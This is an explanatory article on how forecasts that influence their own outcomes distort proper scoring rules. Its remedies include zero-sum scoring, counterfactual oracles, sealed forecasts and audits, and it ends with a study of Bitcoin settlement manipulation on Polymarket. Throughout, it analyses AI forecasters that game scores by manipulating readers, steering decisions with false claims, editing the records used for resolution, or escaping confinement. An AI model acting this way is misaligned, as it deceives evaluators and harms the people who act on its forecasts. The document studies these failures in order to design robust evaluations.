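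The forecaster gains from exaggerating because a small inaccuracy barely worsens the score. With the stronger reaction, moving from 70% to 71% adds about 0.00004 to the penalty for inaccuracy and takes 0.0016 off the penalty for uncertainty. The added penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the reduction grows roughly in proportion to it. A small enough exaggeration therefore always improves the score, however weak the influence, unless the accurate forecast is exactly 50%. If the accurate forecast is below 50%, the forecaster does better by understating the probability.

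Readers can also react against a forecast. If a high forecast makes the maintainers relax, f might be 0.84 − 0.2p, which again has its fixed point at 70%. The best-scoring forecast is then about 67%, because a slightly lower forecast makes the release a little more likely and so easier to predict.

In all these cases, the forecaster can choose forecasts for their effect on events only if it knows roughly how its readers will react. Without that knowledge, its forecasts may still change events, but unintentionally. The algebra shows what the score rewards, but it doesn't show whether a trained model would learn to choose forecasts this way.

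### Several accurate forecasts, or none

If f has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point, which is a forecast p that remains accurate after it is issued. The chance f(p) can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0% or above 100% when the forecast is 100%, so the graph of f must meet the line where the chance equals the forecast. If the slope of f always stays between -1 and 1, they meet only once. With stronger reactions, there can be several accurate forecasts, and they can give the event very different probabilities.

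Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is accurate if the newspaper prints it. An accurate forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. A forecaster restricted to accurate forecasts would avoid 60% but would have no reason to choose 10%, which leaves the bank probably safe, over 90%, which makes a run probable.

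If the forecaster is free to be inaccurate, the formula gives a worse result: the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which would very probably cause one. A forecast of 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and has an expected penalty of 0.054. The best forecast near the calm end, about 3%, has an expected penalty of 0.078.

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the preference for extremes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under every strictly proper rule, an accurate forecast that lies between two other accurate forecasts scores worse than at least one of them. For a yes-or-no question, the accurate forecast with the best score is always the highest or the lowest. An honest forecaster that can choose among several accurate forecasts therefore still has a reason, unrelated to what people want, to prefer some futures over others.

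If f jumps, there may be no accurate forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the system predicts 90%, the patient gets the care and the chance of dying is actually 20%. If it predicts 20%, the patient doesn't get the care and the chance is actually 90%.

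The best-scoring forecast for this patient is exactly 70%, the highest number that does not trigger the extra care. Its expected Brier penalty is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, while any forecast above 70% has an expected penalty of at least 0.41. So the system gets its best score with a forecast that leaves the patient a 10% chance of survival, when the extra care would have raised it to 80%. Under the theorem by Boeken and colleagues, every forecast can be wrong when the forecast can affect the event, and the hospital's rule is one way this can happen.

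In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion using a different standard of accuracy, taken from work on *outcome indistinguishability*. Forecasts meet this standard if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish real outcomes from ones simulated with the forecasts. Perdomo proves that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently in this sense, however the predictions influence them. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable, so accuracy by this standard doesn't make the influence harmless either.

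### How large the error can get

The examples used straight lines and the Brier score, but Oesterheld and colleagues work with any strictly proper rule and any smooth reaction. For a yes-or-no question, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability p, with higher scores now better. Under the Brier rule G(p) is −p(1 − p). If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

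p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. On the right, f′ is the slope of the reaction, G′ measures how much the expected score improves as the event becomes more likely, and G″ measures how sharply the rule penalizes a misstatement. The forecaster exaggerates more when it has more influence and when the reward for a predictable event is large compared with the penalty for a misstatement.

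The equation also explains one of their main theorems. The best forecast is accurate only if the right side is zero. This requires either that the reaction be perfectly flat at that point or that the forecast be the value where G′ is zero, which is 50% under the Brier rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a reaction drawn at random from a suitably broad family of smooth curves, the probability that either condition holds is zero. The theorem covers only forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%, because a forecast of 0% or 100% that makes itself come true can be both accurate and optimal.

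A second theorem gives an upper limit on the error, in terms of the same quantities, for any number of outcomes. Under the Brier rule with two outcomes, the limit is the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example with a slope of 0.2, the limit is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053, which equals the gap between 76.7% and 71.3%. Since no forecast is more than 50 percentage points from 50%, the error with a slope of 0.2 is at most ten points.

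Under the log score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most about 0.22 times the slope of f(p), the chance of the event after a forecast of p, compared with 0.5 times under the Brier score. If the maintainers react so that f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p, the best forecast under the log score is about 85%, which makes the chance 76%. The distortion is smaller than under the Brier score, where the best forecast is 100%, partly because the log score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong claim of certainty.

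Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions, they made the event's probability a linear function of the forecast, with slopes from 0 to 1 and fixed points from 0% to 100%. The largest errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, the highest-scoring forecast can be wrong by 25 percentage points. The errors shrank at steeper slopes because the event's probability follows the forecast more closely.

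A forecaster can have a large effect on the outcome even when its error is small. With a slope of 0.9 and a fixed point at 51%, the best forecast is 100%, and the chance after it is issued is 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.49 = 95.1%. The forecast is off by less than five points, but it has moved the chance from close to even to nearly certain. Someone who compared the forecaster's predictions with the outcomes would probably call it excellent.

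For questions with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random reactions and obtained results for 948, after stopping the runs that took too long. They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared errors on the five probabilities. The error averaged 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The position of the fixed point mattered slightly more than the strength of the influence. Random reactions of this kind are often strong, so averages from this artificial setup are little evidence of how wrong a published forecast is likely to be.

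### Did any real forecast move its outcome?

Applying the theory requires the slope of f, which is very hard to measure for real forecasts because each question resolves only once. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a blog post that collects suspected cases, describes some of them as speculative.

The most persuasive case is a projection, published in the summer of 2014, of up to 1.4 million cases in the West African Ebola epidemic by early 2015. The real number was far lower, and a later account credited the projection with triggering the international response that helped to avoid the worst. But the projection assumed no further intervention, so it did not strictly fail. It's also unclear how much of the response would have happened without it.

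Forecasts may also affect elections. Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a high chance of winning, and some of her supporters may have stayed at home as a result. The post presents this only as plausible. It has somewhat better evidence for a different route. James Comey, then FBI director, later acknowledged that assuming Clinton would win was a factor in his decision to tell Congress he had reopened the investigation into her emails. But Comey could have expected her to win without any particular forecast, so even this doesn't show that a published probability changed the result.

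A case from 2017 shows more directly how a fake poll moved another forecast. That July, a previously unknown firm, Delphi Analytica, published a poll in which the singer Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26% in Michigan. On the prediction market PredictIt, a contract that paid out if Stabenow was re-elected fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. Kid Rock later said that he would take a "hard look" at running. The price movement is well documented, but the effect on the race is a guess. If a test scores forecasts against a market price, however, moving the price changes the outcome being scored, even if the race is unaffected.

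A forecast's accuracy does not show whether it influenced the outcome, according to an older argument about election polls that the post quotes. A pollster who allows for voters' reactions can always find at least one prediction that will come true without changing who would have won had nothing been published. There may also be predictions that would come true but change the winner. If the pollster publishes one of those, the result will look like a success for polling.

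These cases show that the mechanism is credible, but they aren't enough to estimate the slope. The slope is probably close to zero for an obscure question on a benchmark that few people read, but it could be large for a forecast that a central bank, a hospital or a bank's depositors act on.

### Scoring rules designed for influence

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found a scoring rule that makes the error negligible. The error is the slope times G′/G″, so the designer needs G″ to be always much larger than G′. An exponential curve does this. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), then G″(p) = K e^(Kp), and the error is at most the slope divided by K. If the slope has a known limit, the designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

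However, the stakes then vary enormously between questions. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope may be as high as 0.4, K has to be 40. The penalty for misstating a probability near two-thirds is then e^(40/6), or almost 800, times the penalty for the same misstatement near one-half. A model trained with this rule might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high, and a human expert would earn far more on some questions than on others. Another of their theorems shows that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

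The exponential rule also leaves the choice between fixed points open to manipulation. Its expected score rises with the probability of "yes", so if the question is whether the bank will suffer a run, the forecaster has an incentive to choose a forecast of 90% over one of 10%, even though either would be accurate if issued. The designer can reverse this incentive by asking whether the bank will avoid a run, but has to know in advance which answer would be good for people.

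With three or more outcomes, even this solution fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any limit on the forecaster's influence, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below some minimum, and that when the influence is weak, this minimum is at least proportional to it. With two outcomes, the forecaster can only raise or lower a single probability, but with three it can also move its forecast between distributions that would earn an honest forecaster the same score. In their construction, misreporting in this way makes the true distribution easier to predict, and the forecaster gains more from this than it loses by being inaccurate.

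### Auditing the forecaster

Chan adds an auditor who may discover that the forecaster has misreported and impose a penalty. The expected penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the event's probability before anything was published. If a financial institution misreports a key figure, for example, a court might obtain documents showing what it really believed.

If the forecaster still receives a strictly proper score, audits reduce the exaggeration without removing it. Suppose the event has an original chance of 70%, the slope is 0.4, and the expected audit penalty is (K/2)(p − 0.7)². Chan's formula for the best forecast under the Brier rule then becomes 0.7 + 0.16/(K + 0.4). The best forecast is 81% with K = 1 and 71.5% with K = 10, where a ten-point misstatement carries an expected penalty of 0.05. No finite K brings the forecast down to exactly 70%, because a tiny misstatement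 brings only a negligible audit penalty and a negligible loss of accuracy.

Chan proposes giving the forecaster the same score whatever happens, so that it has nothing to gain from influencing the event. The audit penalty gives it a reason to report the original probability. A human expert under this scheme would receive a fixed salary and be fined for dishonesty.

This removes the incentive, but it also gives up the main advantage of testing against future events, which is that the events themselves provide the answer. The auditor now has to know the right probability, or at least recognise a wrong one, and an examiner who could already do that would have much less need for the test. Chan admits that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true probability, and that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

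It is also unclear which probability the forecaster should report. In Chan's other model of influence, confident forecasts push the event's chance back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. If the original chance is 70% and the forecaster publishes 70%, the chance falls to 66.8%. A forecast of about 67.5% would still be accurate after publication. Chan counts any departure from the original 70% as manipulation, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues treat the fixed point, here about 67.5%, as the honest answer. An examiner has to decide which of the two forecasts the test should reward.

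### Making forecasters compete

Often a forecast affects the event only because someone reads it and decides what to do. The hospital can therefore ask how likely the patient is to die with the extra care and how likely without it. Once the doctors have chosen, the forecast has no further effect on that patient, so each answer can be accurate.

But the forecaster can now influence the choice. Under the Brier rule, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the patient gets the care and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if not. The forecaster can therefore lower its expected penalty by falsely claiming that the care would raise the risk to 95%, so that the doctors withhold it. Because the doctors never try the care, nobody finds out that the claim was false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule for a single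 forecaster removes this incentive unless it treats some outcomes differently from others.

Hudson avoids this result by using at least two forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others. With two, each forecaster's score is its own ordinary score minus its rival's. A change that makes the event easier to predict helps both equally. If both are honest, the difference is zero whether or not the patient gets the care, so neither gains by steering the doctors towards the more predictable option.

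The doctors also need a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In one version of the scheme, they consider only the most favourable forecast for each action and then take the action that looks best. If one forecaster says that the care leads to a 95% chance of death and the other honestly says 20%, the doctors give the care. The lying forecaster's expected penalty is then worse than its rival's by (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.56. If both lie, either can outscore the other by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities.

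Other ways of combining the forecasts also work, including averaging them when there are exactly two forecasters. But Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum relative scoring can provide the guarantee. Ordinary scoring of one model at a time therefore won't produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

This works only if the actions are described in enough detail. A forecaster that can't influence which restaurant someone chooses may still influence what they order there. Hudson shows that a long list of detailed actions is manageable, because the decision-maker can keep halving it and asking which half would lead to the better result.

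Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A separate, randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with attractive forecasts. The training deliberately rewarded the effect of the forecasts on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the model became the most accurate on whichever action the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose both on the chosen action and across all eight, and the decision-maker did better.

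An evaluator normally sees outcomes only for the action that someone took. The manipulative model scored best on those outcomes, so it would have ranked first on a leaderboard.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster than training in a setting where the forecasts had no influence.

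The proofs rely on the strong assumption that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. If a rival always answers 50%, its Brier penalty is always 0.25, and subtracting that constant leaves a better-informed forecaster with the same incentive to manipulate as if it were alone. The experiments used copies of one model, which come closer to sharing the same beliefs, so they provide little evidence about rivals with different information. Hudson also wants further work to close this gap.

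Prediction markets offer related protection. Oesterheld and colleagues show in a simple model that if each trader has little weight in the market, the price settles near a fixed point, because no single trader can move the event very much. That fixed point may still be the wrong one, such as the 90% chance of a bank run.

Hudson's scheme suits a hospital or a company better than a public benchmark. It needs a decision-maker who lists the possible actions and commits to a way of choosing between them, and thousands of depositors reading a newspaper do neither. A benchmark also has to rank forecasters who have different information, and the proofs don't cover that case. Benchmark organisers would usually find it easier to withhold the forecasts from readers until the questions have resolved.

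## Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast that nobody reads cannot change an event through its readers. If an examiner scores only such forecasts, the forecaster has nothing to gain from exaggerating to influence readers. But people usually ask for forecasts because they want to use them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed hiding a few forecasts at random, scoring only those, and letting people read the rest. They call an AI system that can only answer questions an *oracle*, and one scored this way a *counterfactual oracle*.

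### Letting chance pick the forecasts that count

On the question of whether version 3.0 of the software library will appear by 30 November, the design works like this:

1. The oracle submits its forecast, p, and nobody looks at it yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the forecast, with a chance of, say, 5%.
3. If the draw hides it, people never see it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
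4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever it said, and its operators shut it down. Only then do people read the forecast.

The oracle must give one forecast for both cases, but only the hidden case affects its reward. Suppose the release has a 60% chance if the maintainers see no forecast and a chance of 0.42 + 0.4p if they read a forecast of p. If they read every forecast and the examiner scored every one, a forecast of 100% would score best. With the random draw, the maintainers' reaction doesn't affect the expected Brier penalty, which is 0.05 × [(p − 0.6)² + 0.24] and is lowest at p = 60%.

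This works only if, once the draw has hidden the forecast, the chance of the event is the same whatever the forecast was:

P(Y = 1 | hidden, do(p)) = P(Y = 1 | hidden) for every p.

This is the forecast-invariance of Boeken and colleagues, but it has to hold only in the cases that count towards the score.

Armstrong (2019) explains in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the idea also works without a reward. A program that predicts the next item in a series of observations receives a special signal whenever its prediction is hidden, and it is always asked to predict as if it had received that signal. Its operators can also ask what it would predict without the signal. In the software example, the answers might be 60% if nobody reads the forecast and 70%, the fixed point, if people do. The difference is an estimate of how much the forecast can change the event's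 probability.

The forecaster must not be able to guess which forecasts will stay hidden. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the questions whose forecasts stay hidden as a random sample of all the questions, chosen after the model has answered. The model therefore can't behave well only on the sample. People may still see the question while they work out the answer, as long as the forecast stays isolated until it is scored.

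Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the prediction, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When people read it, the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict the fixed profits, so its error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did. By their formula, even a perfectly trained network would miss by 30% of the fixed profit whenever people read its prediction.

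### The price of hiding only a few

Armstrong and O'Rourke don't calculate how many questions their design needs. Suppose an examiner needs 660 scored questions, a number that depends on how small a difference in skill the test has to detect. If the draw hides 5% of the forecasts, the examiner has to ask 660/0.05 = 13,200 questions, which is more than 26 rounds of ForecastBench at its present size.

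| Share hidden | Questions needed for 660 scores | Forecasts people can read |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13,200 | 12,540 |
| 20% | 3,300 | 2,640 |
| 50% | 1,320 | 660 |
| 100% | 660 | 0 |

These figures are averages, so with 13,200 questions the examiner has roughly an even chance of getting fewer than 660 scores. To be 95% sure of having enough, the examiner would need about 14,100 questions.

Someone has to write all 13,200 questions and the model has to answer them, but the examiner needs outcomes only for the 660 hidden ones. FutureSearch's expert took 13 minutes per question. At that rate, resolving the hidden questions by hand would take 143 hours, compared with 2,860 hours for all of them.

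People also have to do without the hidden forecasts, some of which they may badly want. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect them to ask the same question again, perhaps in different words. If they read the second answer and act on it, a published forecast influences the outcome used to score the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden.

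In the discussion of *oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, a reader suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers would be hidden too. Armstrong replied that it would be better to limit repeated questions. If each answer has a 5% chance of being hidden, the chance that three in a row are hidden is only 1 in 8,000. A person who has asked three times without getting an answer may do something unusual out of frustration, and the oracle would base all its forecasts on that situation.

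Some questions also need people to act even when the forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone still has to try it when nobody sees the forecast, or there will be no outcome to score.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that shows users every forecast. The system computes each one using an internal model of a world where nobody reads it. This suits users better but doesn't help an examiner, because every real outcome comes from a world where people may have read the forecast.

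### Sealing every forecast

If an examiner only wants to know how accurate a model is, nobody needs to read its forecasts before the questions resolve. The examiner can hide every forecast until its question has resolved, so with 660 questions they can score all 660 forecasts.

In 2009, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues at ETH Zurich sealed real forecasts in this way in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. They wanted to show that they could recognise financial bubbles and predict roughly when they would end. They kept the forecasts secret partly because of liability and ethics, and partly because publication might encourage speculation. They also wanted to show that they weren't publishing only their successes.

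The researchers wrote each forecast in a document and published the document's *hash*, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The researchers posted the hashes on a public preprint server, which independently recorded the date and kept every earlier version of the list. They announced the release date in advance, promised to publish every forecast, and said they were not running a similar experiment anywhere else.

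Four days after the launch, they added hashes from a stronger formula because people were concerned that the original, MD5, was vulnerable. In the third round, described in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), they used only the stronger hashes.

When Sornette and colleagues opened their first four forecasts in May 2010, they judged that Brazil's stock index and the gold price had changed course within the predicted periods. A corporate bond index had changed course just before they made the forecast. Cotton was still in a bubble, so they couldn't yet say whether that forecast was right. A hash proves what a forecaster wrote, but the researchers hadn't specified what would count as a success, so they had to decide afterwards how to grade the forecasts. An examiner should therefore fix the resolution rule and the scoring formula before sealing the forecasts.

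The cotton forecast became public while its outcome was still open, because its publication date was fixed. In a test of AI forecasters, it would be safer to publish each forecast only after its question has resolved. If several questions are related, the examiner should wait until all of them have resolved, since a forecast about a release by November also gives readers information about a release by December.

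A hash hides a bare probability less well than a long document. If the file contains only a whole percentage, an outsider can hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches. Agents in *Foresight Arena* add a secret 32-byte value before computing the hash, which makes guessing impractical. But they reveal their forecasts soon after the submission deadline, often before the events are decided, so the forecasts can still influence those events.

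An examiner who lets agents wait to reveal their forecasts until the outcomes are known has to stop them from withholding the bad ones. The examiner can keep a copy of every forecast, or give each unrevealed forecast the maximum Brier penalty of 1.

The original forecast also has to stay secret, and publishing its hash doesn't ensure that. The examiner could encrypt the forecast as soon as it arrives and give the key to someone with no stake in the event. The model's written reasoning and any logs that its provider keeps need the same protection. For example, *Foresight Arena* lets agents publish their full reasoning, which would reveal a sealed forecast if they published it too early.

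Even a provisional score can reveal the forecast. If the crowd's forecast is 60% and the examiner publishes that the sealed forecast's squared distance from it is 0.04, anyone can work out that the sealed forecast is 40% or 80%. For sensitive events, such as a bank run, the question may need to stay secret too, because news that someone is testing forecasts of a run could worry depositors.

### When other forecasts stay public

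Hiding one oracle's forecast does not stop people from reading another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle forecasts prices as if nobody will see its forecast, but people will still see DeepMind's, so it has to predict the effect of that forecast. DeepMind's oracle has to do the same for OpenAI's.

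Suppose the software maintainers read whichever forecast is available, and one oracle starts at 60%. The other works out that a visible forecast of 60% would make the chance 66%, and reports 66%. The first then moves to 68.4%, and they continue until both reach the fixed point of 70%. The earlier example of a bank run had fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. There, the two forecasts would move towards 10% if they started below 60% and towards 90% if they started above it. So the oracles could settle on a forecast that makes a run likely, even though neither gains from influencing its readers.

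A comment under Dai's post raises the same problem and suggests that the oracles would need to share a random draw. If two oracles each hide 5% of their forecasts independently, both forecasts on a question are hidden only 0.25% of the time, so it would take 264,000 questions to get 660 with no visible forecast from either. With a shared draw, it would take 13,200. Hiding all the forecasts on a question is easier in a sealed benchmark, because the organiser can keep every forecast hidden until the question resolves.

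*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more pessimistic about very capable systems. Even if people commit in advance to ignoring a model's output whenever a quantum random number generator gives a certain result, the model might still predict that other AI systems will work out what it would have said and that people will read those predictions. Its hidden output would then influence events again. The paper concludes that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes say it is unclear how to train an oracle for such a world, because no real question can resolve there.

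For a test of accuracy, though, other people's forecasts are usually harmless. They are part of the world, like opinion polls and market prices, and a forecaster that correctly predicts their effect deserves credit. They become a problem when the forecaster has some control over what the others publish.

### Public copies of the model being tested

A popular chatbot creates this problem. While an examiner keeps one copy's forecast sealed, thousands of other copies may be answering the same question for the public. If the maintainers ask one of them whether version 3.0 will be ready, its answer may affect the release.

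Suppose the maintainers react to a public forecast as before. If the model forecasts 70% both in public and in the sealed test, its expected penalty is 0.21. If its public copies instead forecast 100%, which raises the chance of the event to 82%, the sealed copy can honestly forecast 82% and have an expected penalty of 0.148. The model gets a better score even though nobody read the sealed forecast, because its public copies made the event easier to predict.

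Replacing the sealed forecast with a different number would change nothing in the world, so the forecast has no influence on the outcome. But the forecaster must also be unable to influence the outcome through its other behaviour, and the same model answers the public. People act on its advice, which can affect the outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a more deliberate form of influence, in which a model reasons that similarly trained models will give similar predictions and chooses one that would come true if they all gave it.

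The effect is probably tiny for most questions, since few of the people who decide the outcome will have asked the model. An examiner can reduce it further by choosing events that the model's users can't affect, or by testing a model before its public release. Testing before release is only a partial precaution, because the unreleased model may resemble the version that the public is already using. Making the public copies refuse every question on the test would be more thorough, but it would inconvenience users and might reveal the test questions.

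### Influence that doesn't need a reader

Sealing forecasts does not stop a forecaster, such as an agent with tools or money at stake, from influencing the event by other means. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle can affect the world only through its answers and that nobody can manipulate the automatic scoring system.

Dai at first argued that a simple program comparing the forecast with the outcome would leave nothing to exploit. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the program still runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might affect. Dai later agreed that the problem was bigger than it had seemed, because a system whose goal is to make its forecast match the recorded answer could also try to change the answer if it escaped its confinement.

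A reader of the *oracle paper* post suggested that the oracle might answer every question with the same manipulative message, knowing that someone would eventually read it and give the oracle what it wanted. Armstrong replied that the reward covers only one question at a time, and that the oracle's episode ends before anyone reads an unhidden answer. The reader thought this assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward and can limit it to a single question, but a trained model may not end up caring only about that reward.

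### From sealed forecasts to published ones

A model that does well on sealed forecasts may be less accurate when its forecasts are published, because people can act on what they read. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention that can change the outcomes it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a customer is a poor credit risk may charge a higher interest rate, which changes the customer's finances.

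In the software example, the sealed forecast of 60% is correct. If the maintainers read it, the chance rises to 66%, and the forecast is six points too low. The difference can be much larger. In Hudson's hospital example, a forecast that a patient has a 90% chance of dying is correct if it stays sealed and the doctors don't give extra care. If they read it and give extra care, the patient will probably survive.

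The published forecast would then look badly wrong, although it told the doctors what they needed to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about warnings, which people want to prevent the outcomes they predict. Whether the drop in accuracy matters depends on what readers want to know. Doctors choosing a treatment want to know the risk without treatment, while an investor who can't affect the outcome wants to know what will happen once everyone has read the forecast.

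An examiner who needs to know how published forecasts will perform can use the random draw again. Because chance decides which forecasts people read, a systematic difference in outcomes between the hidden and published groups must come from publication. That difference estimates the average effect of readers' reactions. If about half the events happen, comparing 660 hidden questions with 12,540 published ones would measure the average change in how often the events happen to within about four percentage points, but the examiner would have to resolve all 13,200 questions.

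The average can still hide large effects. If half the forecasts make people hurry and the other half make them relax, events may occur equally often overall in the published and unpublished groups, even though publication changed many of the outcomes. The examiner would have to decide before the test which forecasts would probably raise the chance of an event and which would probably lower it, then compare the published and unpublished groups separately for each kind.

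## When the forecaster can act on the event or on its record

Keeping a forecast secret does not stop an agent from writing the missing code for version 3.0 of the software library, which changes the event, or from editing the release page, which changes only the record. Either action helps a forecaster that predicted a release. A second check can expose a false record, since nobody can download version 3.0, but if the agent has changed the event, every accurate check will confirm the answer because it is now true.

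The wording of a question can remove the difference between changing an event and changing its record. If the question asks whether the release page will list version 3.0, editing the page changes the event itself, and the answer is yes even if the download fails. Question writers often name a single source because that makes the rule easy to apply, but it also lets the forecaster know which source to tamper with.

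The best evidence on both kinds of influence comes from prediction markets, where people and their trading programs bet money on the outcome. This evidence applies to AI forecasters only by analogy, because traders choose their own bets and are free to act before the outcome is settled, while a model in a forecasting test usually has no money and few tools.

### Bitcoin bets that last five minutes

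On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin at the end of a five-minute period is at or above its price at the start. A new period begins every five minutes. A trader who holds the "up" side can raise the price that decides the bet by buying Bitcoin just before the period ends. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this in the 16,073 periods with trading up to 8 April.

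Manipulation may be worth the trouble even though the prize is small, because a manipulator only has to move Bitcoin's price across its starting price in the final seconds, and the two are usually close. In half of the periods, Bitcoin ended within 0.066% of its starting price. In the median period, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts, each worth at most $1, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

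The contract settled on a price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Moving the price far enough on Binance can still push the combined price past the contract's threshold, because traders who profit from price differences between exchanges keep the prices close together.

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance after the launch with trading between July and early October 2025, before Polymarket had any of these contracts. Relative to the rest of the period, net order flow (the gap between buying and selling) in the last ten seconds was about 50% higher after the launch than before. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods where Polymarket's price still gave each side a 40–60% chance ten seconds before the close. In those undecided periods, Binance's price reversed about a quarter of its last ten seconds' movement within the next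 ten seconds, compared with about a tenth in the others. If news had caused the late trading, the price should have stayed at its new level.

To find the periods that manipulators had probably affected, the researchers divided the net order flow in each period's last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in that period. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 periods, as manipulated. In these periods, the late flow was at least 16 times the typical flow. A disproportionate share of them fell at night in Western time zones and at weekends, when it takes less money to move the price.

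The next table shows how often the favourite lost, grouped by its Polymarket probability ten seconds before the close.

| Favourite's chance on Polymarket | Underdog wins, normal periods | Underdog wins, large late orders in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

In the last row, late orders went against the favourite in about half of the manipulated periods, and in 34% of those cases they overturned a nearly certain result. The comparison is weak evidence of motive. Any large purchase raises the price, including one by a trader who has just read some news, so even honest late trading would produce some contrast. The reversal after the close is better evidence that the buyers wanted to move the price.

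One innocent explanation is hedging. Market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell Polymarket contracts, lose money on the "up" contracts they have sold if Bitcoin rises. They can protect themselves by buying Bitcoin, and in doing so might unintentionally push up its price.

Dai and colleagues reject hedging by market makers as the main explanation because the late orders also overturned bets that were nearly decided. When one side is almost certain to win, a small move in Bitcoin's price barely changes the contract's value, so market makers have almost nothing to hedge. In undecided periods they do have something to hedge, but the orders came too late to fit that explanation. The market makers' exposure grew steadily to about 1,350 contracts by the start of the last ten seconds, so their hedging should have grown steadily too. Instead, the cumulative net flow on Binance was close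 to zero after 215 of the 300 seconds, and then roughly $1.7 million arrived in the last ten.

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of every wallet, or account. They counted a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both criteria. Together they gained $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

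The researchers inferred who the manipulators were from their profits, so these figures need some care. Selecting traders by profit will always produce a group that won, with the losses falling on everyone else. Traders who were merely lucky would also do no better than average in other periods. The $8.2 million is therefore a reasonable guide to how much money was at stake in these periods, but it doesn't prove that the owners of the 821 wallets placed the orders on Binance.

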